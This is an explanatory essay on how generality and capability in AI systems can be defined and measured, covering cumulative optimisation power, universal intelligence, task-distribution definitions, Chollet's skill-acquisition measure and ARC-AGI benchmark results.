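# Generality in AI systems and cumulative optimisation power as a measure of capability

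## What do generality, capability and optimisation power mean?

Generality, in artificial intelligence (AI), is how widely a system's competence extends. A program that only translates French into English has very little generality, while a person who can translate, cook, drive and settle an argument has much more. Beyond this, researchers disagree about what the competence has to extend across, and about whether to count skills that a system could learn but has not yet learned. A system can therefore be general under one definition and narrow under another.

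Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed cumulative optimisation power in 2022 as a measure of how capable brains and AI systems are. It is the total computation that a brain uses for learning over its lifetime, or that an artificial neural network uses during training. Cannell used it to rank animals, people and AI programs together, and to forecast when AI would match humans.

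This leaves the questions of what generality is and whether we can measure how capable and how general a system is by counting the computation that went into learning. We have to choose a definition of generality before we can check such a count against it.

### Capable but narrow, broad but weak

Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it was as capable at chess as any player alive. But its generality was close to zero, because it could not have played a game of draughts.

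An imaginary household assistant can fetch cups, set timers, read letters aloud, fold towels badly and play noughts and crosses. A ten-year-old would find all of these tasks easy, and the assistant fails as soon as one gets harder, for example when the cup is full or the letter is handwritten. The assistant is imaginary because general-purpose AI still could not do household work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It would be far more general than Deep Blue and far less capable. We can't say which of the two machines is more intelligent until we decide how much range is worth how much difficulty.

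Ordinary usage does not separate generality from capability. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform and how competently it performs them, so the word covers both range and level. A "more capable" model might therefore do harder things, more things, or both. The same glossary contrasts narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess, with general-purpose AI, which does "a variety of tasks". A system can be general-purpose in this sense and still be far from general. For example, the definition includes programs that predict the structure of many kinds of molecule, because people can adapt them to related jobs such as designing peptides.

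Other researchers distinguish generality from capability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier framework from their company, Google DeepMind, that treats the two as separate dimensions and says advanced systems should score well on both. There are also formal measures that give each property its own number.

A system's capability can vary across tasks. Current AI systems do very well on some difficult tests but fail at some things that people find easy, a pattern researchers call a jagged profile. A single figure for how capable a system is will hide this variation.

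### Tasks, environments and agents

Claims of generality come in three sorts, and writers often slide between them.

The most common sense of generality concerns tasks. A task is a goal together with a way of scoring success. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, gives the example of a shopping program that can buy and return goods. If the program is general over tasks, it should also be able to book a hotel and get a refund, because these jobs share most of their parts: filling in forms, navigating a website and following the customer's preferences.

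A system can also be general over environments, the settings it acts in and observes. A robot vacuum cleaner that copes with any floor in any house has one task and many environments. A factory arm that performs thirty operations but works only at one bench is the opposite case. The same survey cites two evaluations of household agents that tested quite different kinds of generalisation. One tested picking up, placing, opening and closing objects across varied indoor settings, and the other tested navigation both indoors and outdoors. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built around handling objects would favour the first agent over the second from the outset.

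Generality over agents is different because it describes a measure rather than the versatility of any system. A measure is general in this sense if it applies to people, animals, machines and groups alike. This requires a loose definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition even within AI; OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that they direct their own processes and use of tools. For comparisons across species and machines, an agent only needs to act towards goals and produce results that somebody can score, so a crow or a football team qualifies.

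Few existing tests work for humans, animals and machines alike. IQ tests rely on problems that adult humans meet in daily life, so *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) judges them badly suited to animals and machines. Psychologists who study animals cannot explain the instructions to their subjects, so they use rewards, mostly food, to draw out the best performance. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and has to tell the machine from the human. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, objects that the test measures likeness to humans, that it gives no gradations, and that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence.

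Dissatisfaction of this kind led to a small discipline named universal psychometrics, which *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) defines as the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject. Its ideal is a universal test that an examiner could give to any subject, working at any speed, and stop at any moment. Cannell seeks the same breadth more directly, by counting operations instead of setting a test. In principle, one can count operations in a honey bee as well as in a language model.

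### Where the term AGI came from

Much of the argument about generality uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means roughly AI as broadly able as a human. The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to describe AI that could run a war economy without people. Such systems would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and stand in for human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from managing a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or designed like the brain.

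Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends about the title, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggesting "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to about 2002. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, say 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* in the mid-2000s, and the term then spread.

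Goertzel liked that the word "general" echoed the "g factor", the single general ability that psychologists infer from how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. The rival term "strong AI" had the drawback of implying that all other systems, even Deep Blue, were "weak". But Goertzel had doubts about the word "general" from the start, because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others and none will ever be totally general. Some systems are still more general than others, and Goertzel later published a formal definition to separate a system's generality from its degree of intelligence.

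The term's two origins gave it two meanings. Gubrud's standard was the human worker, and a system met it by doing the work. The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, required abilities without setting a human standard for them: self-understanding, self-control, solving varied problems in varied contexts, and learning to solve problems unknown when the system was created.

### Networks, synapses and FLOP

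Cannell's measure counts computation, so it needs some account of what a learning system computes.

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, after the cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple adjustment and passes the outcome to the next layer. A trained network stores what it has learned largely in its weights.

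Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the correct one. It then works backwards through the layers to find which small change to each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and moves on to the next example. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), training may go through the whole body of data up to several hundred times.

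The closest thing in a brain to a weighted connection is a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Synapses strengthen or weaken with experience, and neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how animals learn. A human brain has over a hundred trillion synapses.

Numbers of that size are easier to handle as powers of ten. A hundred trillion is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, or 10¹⁴. Adding one to the small raised number multiplies the quantity by ten, which researchers call an order of magnitude. Large differences can look small in this notation, since 10²⁵ is a hundred times 10²³.

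The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Running one example through a toy network with 1,000 weights takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2,000 FLOP. Working backwards to find how the weights should change takes roughly another 4,000, for a total of 6,000 FLOP per example. Training on a million examples therefore takes about 6 billion FLOP, or 6 × 10⁹, which is the network's training compute.

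FLOP is a quantity of operations and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares them to a stock and a flow. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same machine would need about 16,000 years to complete it; developers finish in months because they run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every seventeen months.

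The FLOP is a less consistent unit of work than it appears. Chips can do the same calculations on numbers with fewer digits, and so do more of them for the same money. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* includes a small network that makes no errors even in a four-bit format. Training compute also leaves out the work a model does when people use it. This omission matters more now that developers get better answers by letting models compute for longer before they reply.

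Brains are even harder to measure in FLOP, because they do no floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that any FLOP figure for a brain is a rough translation. The figure depends on how many operations we choose to count for each signal crossing a synapse, and so does Cannell's comparison of animals with machines.

### Optimisation power as result and as effort

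Optimising means steering things towards an outcome that ranks higher on some scale of preference. "Optimisation power" has two senses, and measurements of the same event can be very different depending on which is used.

The older sense of optimisation power concerns the quality of the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory and risks of AI, proposed measuring how unlikely it would be to get an outcome at least as good by chance. His method ranks all the possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one achieved, and divides by the total. Suppose the result is one in a million. The base-2 logarithm of a million, or the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach it, is about 20, so the optimiser has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation power.

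Ten numbered cards can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, only one of which is correct, so putting them in sequence counts as nearly 22 bits of optimisation. A child who looks at the cards and sorts them in under a minute gets the same score as a machine that shuffles them at random and checks each result until the right order turns up, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

One reader of the essay complained that the formula left out the number of trials. Another proposed using "power" for the effect that a mind has on the world, whatever goes on inside it, and "effort" for the resources used in the search, which the reader described as roughly the number of rounds times the resources used in each. The essay defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain* optimisation, where "efficient" accounts for effort and "cross-domain" for generality, so Yudkowsky never treated bits in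 a single domain as the whole of intelligence.

Cannell measures effort by multiplying the operations in each learning step by the number of steps, which is very nearly that reader's formula. (The word "power" is misleading here, since in physics power is a rate and Cannell's quantity is a total.) The measure doesn't account for whether the learning succeeded, so a network trained on random noise scores the same as an identical network trained for as many steps on an encyclopaedia. Cannell replies that such waste is rare among the systems worth ranking, because evolution selects against brains that waste energy and companies are under similar pressure not to pay for training runs that teach a network nothing.

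## Can generality be defined as average success over all tasks and environments?

One way to define generality is as a system's average success across all possible environments. A system that did well in almost all of them would score high, and one that could only play chess would score close to zero. But this definition requires choosing how much each environment counts, and that choice can change how systems rank.

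### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out the best-known version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started with the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula.

In their set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. The player can learn the goal from the rewards without an explanation, so the same set-up works for a dog, a person or a program.

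The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
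- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a few lines of code will print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high K, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will produce them.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of K halves it.

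Suppose there are only three environments, and an agent earns either the full reward or nothing in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 6 | 0.0156 | 0 | 1 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.25** | **0.078** |

Agent A succeeds in one environment but scores more than three times as much as agent B, which succeeds in two. Sixteen successes at K = 6 are worth the same as one success at K = 2. Weighting by simplicity can therefore favour the narrower agent.

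Weighting environments by simplicity doesn't favour every narrow agent. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low, because chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it gets some reward in many simple environments. Most people would want this ranking, but it depends partly on chess being complex, and a specialist in something very simple would score much higher than Deep Blue. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity (K) above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

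K also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a very intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its K is high, but no agent can fail in it. The final score therefore mixes capability with generality, and nobody can tell from the score alone how hard the agent's successes were.

The formula ignores how the agent produces its results. A giant table of ready-made answers would score the same as a clever program that behaved identically. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. They argue that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human because its brain is smaller, so efficiency should not be part of the definition. This is an advantage when testing a measure of effort such as Cannell's, because a definition of generality that already included computation could not serve as an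 independent check.

No one can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also accounts for a program's running time.

### Why not count every environment equally?

Equal weights are possible only with a finite number of environments, because any weight above zero would add up to infinity over infinitely many. Even with a finite number, the average can be useless. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which goes back to David Wolpert's work in the 1990s.

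Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, which makes eight possible worlds. A learner is told whether each of the first two is edible and has to guess whether the third is. The learner's score is the share of the eight worlds in which the guess is right.

Suppose the first two mushrooms turn out to be edible. Two worlds are left, one in which the third is edible and one in which it is poisonous, so either guess is right in exactly one of them. The same holds if the first two are both poisonous, or if one is edible and the other poisonous. Every learner therefore guesses right in four of the eight worlds, whether it expects mushrooms to resemble one another, expects the opposite or tosses a coin.

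Now change the weights. Give 30 per cent to the world where all three mushrooms are edible, 30 per cent to the world where all three are poisonous, and divide the remaining 40 per cent equally among the other six. A learner who guesses that the third mushroom is like the second will be right 73 per cent of the time, and one who guesses the opposite will be right 27 per cent of the time. Uneven weights break the tie whenever they make one answer about the unseen mushroom likelier than the other. (Weights that are uneven only in other ways, for example because they double both worlds in which the first two are edible, leave it in place.)

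Some critics have argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply, because it assumes uniform weights and theirs are not uniform. They are right, but using non-uniform weights makes their choice more important. An agent does well on average if its assumptions match the weights, so every learner is specialised to some extent. This point came up in a later public dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis about whether general intelligence exists.

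Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter accept that preferring the simple explanation will sometimes end badly. In one of their examples, a stranger hands over a $10 note each time the player says "yes", then shoots the player for saying it in the thirteenth round. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew, and a less intelligent person who said "no" would have survived by luck.

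*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number puzzle shows that people who write intelligence tests expect simple answers, but it is much weaker evidence that an environment should count for exactly half as much if its description is one bit longer.

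### Simple for which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as a job that takes one line in one programming language may take ten in another. Legg and Hutter measure K on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and Legg and Hutter call the one they choose the reference machine.

The choice of universal machine matters more in Legg and Hutter's formula than it does for many other purposes. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first loads a translator, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of a translator. A change of ten bits is negligible if K is a million, but the formula uses K as an exponent, so the same change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a thousand.

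In the example of the three environments, a much smaller change is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose that on another machine the first environment takes 6 bits to describe and the third takes 2. Agent A's score falls from 0.25 to 0.016 and agent B's rises from 0.078 to 0.31, so B is now far ahead even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this kind of reversal can bring scores arbitrarily close to either end of the scale. Hutter was by then criticising a measure he had helped to invent. Their test case is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that simpler environments are more likely. If AIXI and the test use the same reference machine, AIXI gets the highest possible score.

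Leike and Hutter then construct an environment in which AIXI's usual first move leads to zero reward for ever and any other first move leads to full reward for ever. A legitimate choice of weights can give this environment nearly all of the total weight, so that AIXI scores almost 0 and any agent that makes a different first move scores almost 1. A similar construction can bring the score of any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, as close as one likes to the maximum. It puts most of the weight on an environment that gives normal rewards as long as the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, and none ever again once it departs from it.

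The natural reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. *Universal Intelligence* had already acknowledged that the reference machine can affect how agents compare, and proposed allowing only simple ones. It predicted that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, implemented a version of the test. They agreed that problematic machines exist, but they got sensible results with a simple and natural one, and the results held up when they made minor changes to it. This is some evidence that ordinary machines will give the same ranking for agents that differ a lot.

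It does not specify which machines are ordinary. Markus Müller tried to answer this by measuring how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but found that the calculation does not converge. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the standard. Rigged machines may also qualify, because their translators can be short. One of Leike and Hutter's machines makes AIXI stick to a prescribed behaviour as long as it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward, and needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the prescribed behaviour, which is short if the behaviour is to do nothing.

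Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of machine. On this view, simplicity is a property of how something is written down, not of what it does. The same multiplication by ten is trivial in decimal notation, where it means adding a zero, but takes more work in binary, where doubling is the trivial operation. An AI program likewise does nothing until hardware interprets it, and whether the result counts as a success depends on the environment, so Bennett considers it pointless to call the program intelligent by itself. Bennett argued earlier, in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), that without an interpreter all behaviours are equally complex.

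Bennett grants that simple models tend to generalise well, and explains this without treating simplicity as a feature of the world. Living things and machines can store only a limited amount, and natural selection favours those that predict accurately, so they do best when they use their shortest descriptions for the rules that apply most widely. If this is right, simplicity is a reasonable guide to generality for living things and machines that have adapted to our world, but it cannot provide neutral weights for all possible worlds.

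Bennett's own definition uses no weights. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more besides. Such rankings are hard to dispute, but few pairs of systems can be ranked this way. Deep Blue can play chess and the imaginary household assistant can fetch cups, but neither can do the other's task, so the definition does not rank them. An average can rank any two systems because its weights set how much playing chess counts relative to fetching cups.

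### Choosing the tasks openly

Recent definitions still use average success, but not over all tasks and environments. Anyone who uses them has to specify a task distribution, which is the set of tasks and how often each one comes up.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from such a distribution. They want this to replace talk of intelligence, which they think also assumes that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test and that a hidden property explains the results. As evidence, they compare language models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that do well on the puzzles do not reliably win the votes. This is evidence against treating the puzzle scores as a guide to usefulness, but weaker evidence against a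 hidden ability, since either test might measure that ability poorly.

Their main argument is a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that the sports have incompatible requirements. But the first engineer had polo on the list from the start. If the next match were squash, that engineer would be in the same position as the one who left out polo. Specifying a distribution makes the choice of tasks visible, but someone still has to choose them.

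The choice of task weights can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose one robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.9 at badminton and 0 at polo, while another scores 0.6 at each. If the sports count equally, both robots average 0.6. If polo counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the first robot drops to 0.45 and the second stays at 0.6. Dhar and colleagues recognise that a mean alone cannot distinguish such different agents, and add a formula for how success is spread over tasks of different difficulty.

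They also argue that a broad test supports firmer predictions than a narrow one. In their theorem, the margin of error for performance on new tasks shrinks by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of tasks tested, so testing a hundred tasks instead of one would make it about ten times smaller. This applies only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, so results from a hundred ball games would not support the same prediction about cooking.

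*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a scoring method and a budget of resources such as computation and time. To qualify, a system must also meet nine requirements, including breadth, transfer from one task to another and realistic confidence in its own answers.

Majumdar measures generality in two ways. One is the average score, and the other is a tail score, which is the score the system reaches on all but a small share of its tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on ninety tasks and 0.1 on the other ten, and all the tasks are equally likely. Its average is 0.82. If users will tolerate poor results on 5 per cent of tasks, its tail score is only 0.1, far below that of a system that scores 0.7 on everything. If they will tolerate 10 per cent, its tail score rises to 0.9. The tail score reveals failures that the average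 hides, but it can change a lot when users' tolerance changes slightly.

Several of Majumdar's theorems are less alarming than they sound. One shows that a system can qualify as AGI under one task distribution but not under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, then on a task it does badly. This rules out a definition that holds for every distribution. It doesn't show how much rankings change between distributions that sensible people might choose, which is an empirical question.

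Another theorem concerns the fragility of a system's claim to be AGI. Majumdar describes it as showing that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy that claim, but the proof requires a change larger than the share of failures the definition allows. If a system may fail on 5 per cent of tasks and currently fails on almost none, about 5 per cent of its tasks would have to change to ones it cannot do before it lost the claim. If it already fails on 4.9 per cent, a change of about 0.1 per cent would be enough.

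Majumdar also argues that no computer program can reliably certify AGI. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar infers that an AI system can't certify its own generality, or that of a successor it has designed. But Rice's theorem covers programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's definition sets a time limit. If the list of tasks is finite and every attempt has a deadline, an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them and calculate its average success. If the list is too long, a random sample is enough for most purposes. A thousand independent draws from the named distribution will usually give the average to within about three percentage points, though sampling can't show whether the examiner named the right distribution.

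### What the average hides

For AI agents that use websites and software, the distribution has to cover several kinds of variation at once. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* arranges them in four levels of increasing difficulty. At the instruction level, only the wording of the job changes, so an agent should treat a slangy request to get to the Bay Area like a formal one for a flight to San Francisco. At the task level, an agent trained to shop online has to look up information on the web instead. At the environment level, an agent that has learned to book flights on American Airlines' website has to book them on Delta's or Southwest's, which are structured differently. At the domain level, an agent has to apply its skills in another line of business, like the shopping program that also books hotels.

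An agent can be strong at one level and weak at the next, so it will look more general on a test of mostly reworded instructions than on a test of new domains. The survey proposes that researchers state exactly which domains, tasks and settings each agent can handle, and call one agent more general than another if it can handle everything the other can. This is close to Bennett's definition and has the same drawback, which is that many pairs of agents cannot be ranked because each can handle something the other cannot.

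In practice most researchers report an overall score, a weighted average of success rates in different categories of task. Some weight each category by its number of examples, and others by its importance or difficulty. The survey cites a web agent with an overall score of 43.1 per cent. It succeeded on 61.3 per cent of tasks that involved exchanging opinions on forums, but on only 14.6 per cent of those that involved managing a website's content. Content management made up less than 6 per cent of the data, so the low success rate there barely affected the overall score.

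The survey's remedy is to also report the standard deviation across categories, which measures how far the category scores lie from the overall score. This would show how uneven the web agent's performance is. But an agent that scores 10 per cent on everything has the same standard deviation, zero, as one that scores 85 per cent on everything, so the measure is only useful alongside the average.

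An average is the right number for someone who will give an agent a typical mixture of jobs and wants to know how often it will succeed. It can also rank any two agents, if everyone accepts the mixture. But a company that wants the web agent to manage its site would learn almost nothing from the figure of 43.1 per cent. Even from the 14.6 per cent, it could not tell whether the agent fails on the hardest jobs, as a novice would, or on easy and hard jobs alike.

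## Is generality what a system can do, or what it can learn to do?

A success rate also doesn't show how an agent acquired its skill. Two agents may score the same on the company's current website, but if the company rebuilds it, one may learn the new layout in ten minutes while the other may need weeks of retraining. Some researchers therefore define generality by how well a system learns new tasks.

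The best-known definition of this kind comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

### Skill that practice can buy

In people, skill is good evidence of an ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and could presumably have learned many other things. The inference fails for machines, because a machine can be skilled without being good at learning. Its developers can write their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's did, or give it more practice than any person could get through.

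Chollet's example of skill that comes from data rather than from generalising is a program that stores every situation it encounters in a video game together with a good response. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and uses that response. The program can hardly generalise, but with unlimited recordings it could master any video game, because no situation would be very different from one it had stored. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the battle game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It played only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

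In Chollet's formula, each task in the scope contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets less credit. The value of a task is a subjective choice. The last three terms are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

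- **Priors** are how much of that program the system already contains before training. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a large French vocabulary costs a system almost nothing in a test of chess.
- **Experience** is the new and relevant information that training supplies. A repeated lesson adds nothing for a learner that took it in the first time, but it counts again for a learner that didn't.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much of the program is still missing for someone who has the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the training examples. If that simple program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing.

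Suppose two programs learn a new card game and both then win 60 per cent of their games. Each starts with a tenth of the solution and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first learns each lesson the first time it sees it, so its experience is 0.9 and its score under Chollet's formula is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. The second needs to see each lesson ten times, so its experience is 9 and its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 9), or about 0.07. An average of success rates would rank the two equally, but the formula scores the first about nine times higher.

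Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, since they depend on shortest programs, as universal intelligence does. Chollet uses the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. A fair test compares systems that start with similar knowledge, gives them the same tasks and measures how much practice each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. The tasks have to be the same because the formula is an average. A system that could learn only one task, but very efficiently, would score high if that task were the whole scope. The breadth in Chollet's definition therefore comes from the choice of scope.

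Chollet's definition would, oddly, give a score close to zero to a machine built with the ability to do every job people do, because it would have nothing left to learn. Measured by average success, the same machine would be extremely general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet grants that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the specified task done. Efficiency in learning matters when the tasks will change in ways the developer cannot foresee.

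The formula counts information and ignores computation, although Chollet mentions that computation and energy could be included. A learner that works on ten examples for a year can score as well as one that works on them for a second. Cannell's measure, by contrast, ignores how much information the learning used.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, made up of puzzles on coloured grids. In one puzzle, each input grid has a red shape and a blue shape apart from each other, and in the output grid the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The test-taker studies a few example pairs of input and output grids, receives a new input and has to draw the output from scratch, with every cell correct.

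The design tries to hold each part of the formula constant. To equalise priors, the puzzles rely only on knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and basic counting and geometry. To limit experience, each puzzle has about three worked examples. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles private so that developers can't prepare for them.

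People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition based on the tests, says that two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97 and 98 per cent. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people had solved. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 is therefore true because of how the puzzles were chosen, and does not mean that a typical person would solve them all.

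AI systems have caught up quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 each. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry solved 91.25 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

The third version replaced puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes turn-based environments in which an agent has to explore and work out the goal by itself. In one maze with guards and moving patrols, nobody tells the player what the guards do or what counts as winning. At the launch in March 2026, people had solved all 135 environments without instructions, while every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M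 to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than the earlier versions to measuring efficiency. For each level, the score is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 20 actions and the AI needs 40, the AI gets 25 per cent for that level. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

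Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, returns its actions to the game and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a "provider adapter", uses the developer's general-purpose features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense old material when it gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had tried similar settings in July.

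| Date (2026) | OpenAI model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent, according to Faisal.

These runs are expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs of about $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run and about $19,000 for the 99.9 per cent run. Even if the cheaper run had covered all 135 environments, it would have cost about $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

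### What the rising scores show

Chollet argued in 2019 that neural networks were much like the program that looks up stored situations. Methods derived from them might one day generalise better, but high skill alone would not prove it; researchers would have to measure how much experience the systems needed. ARC-AGI-3 measures this for experience within the game, and AI now does better than people on that measure. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from AI.

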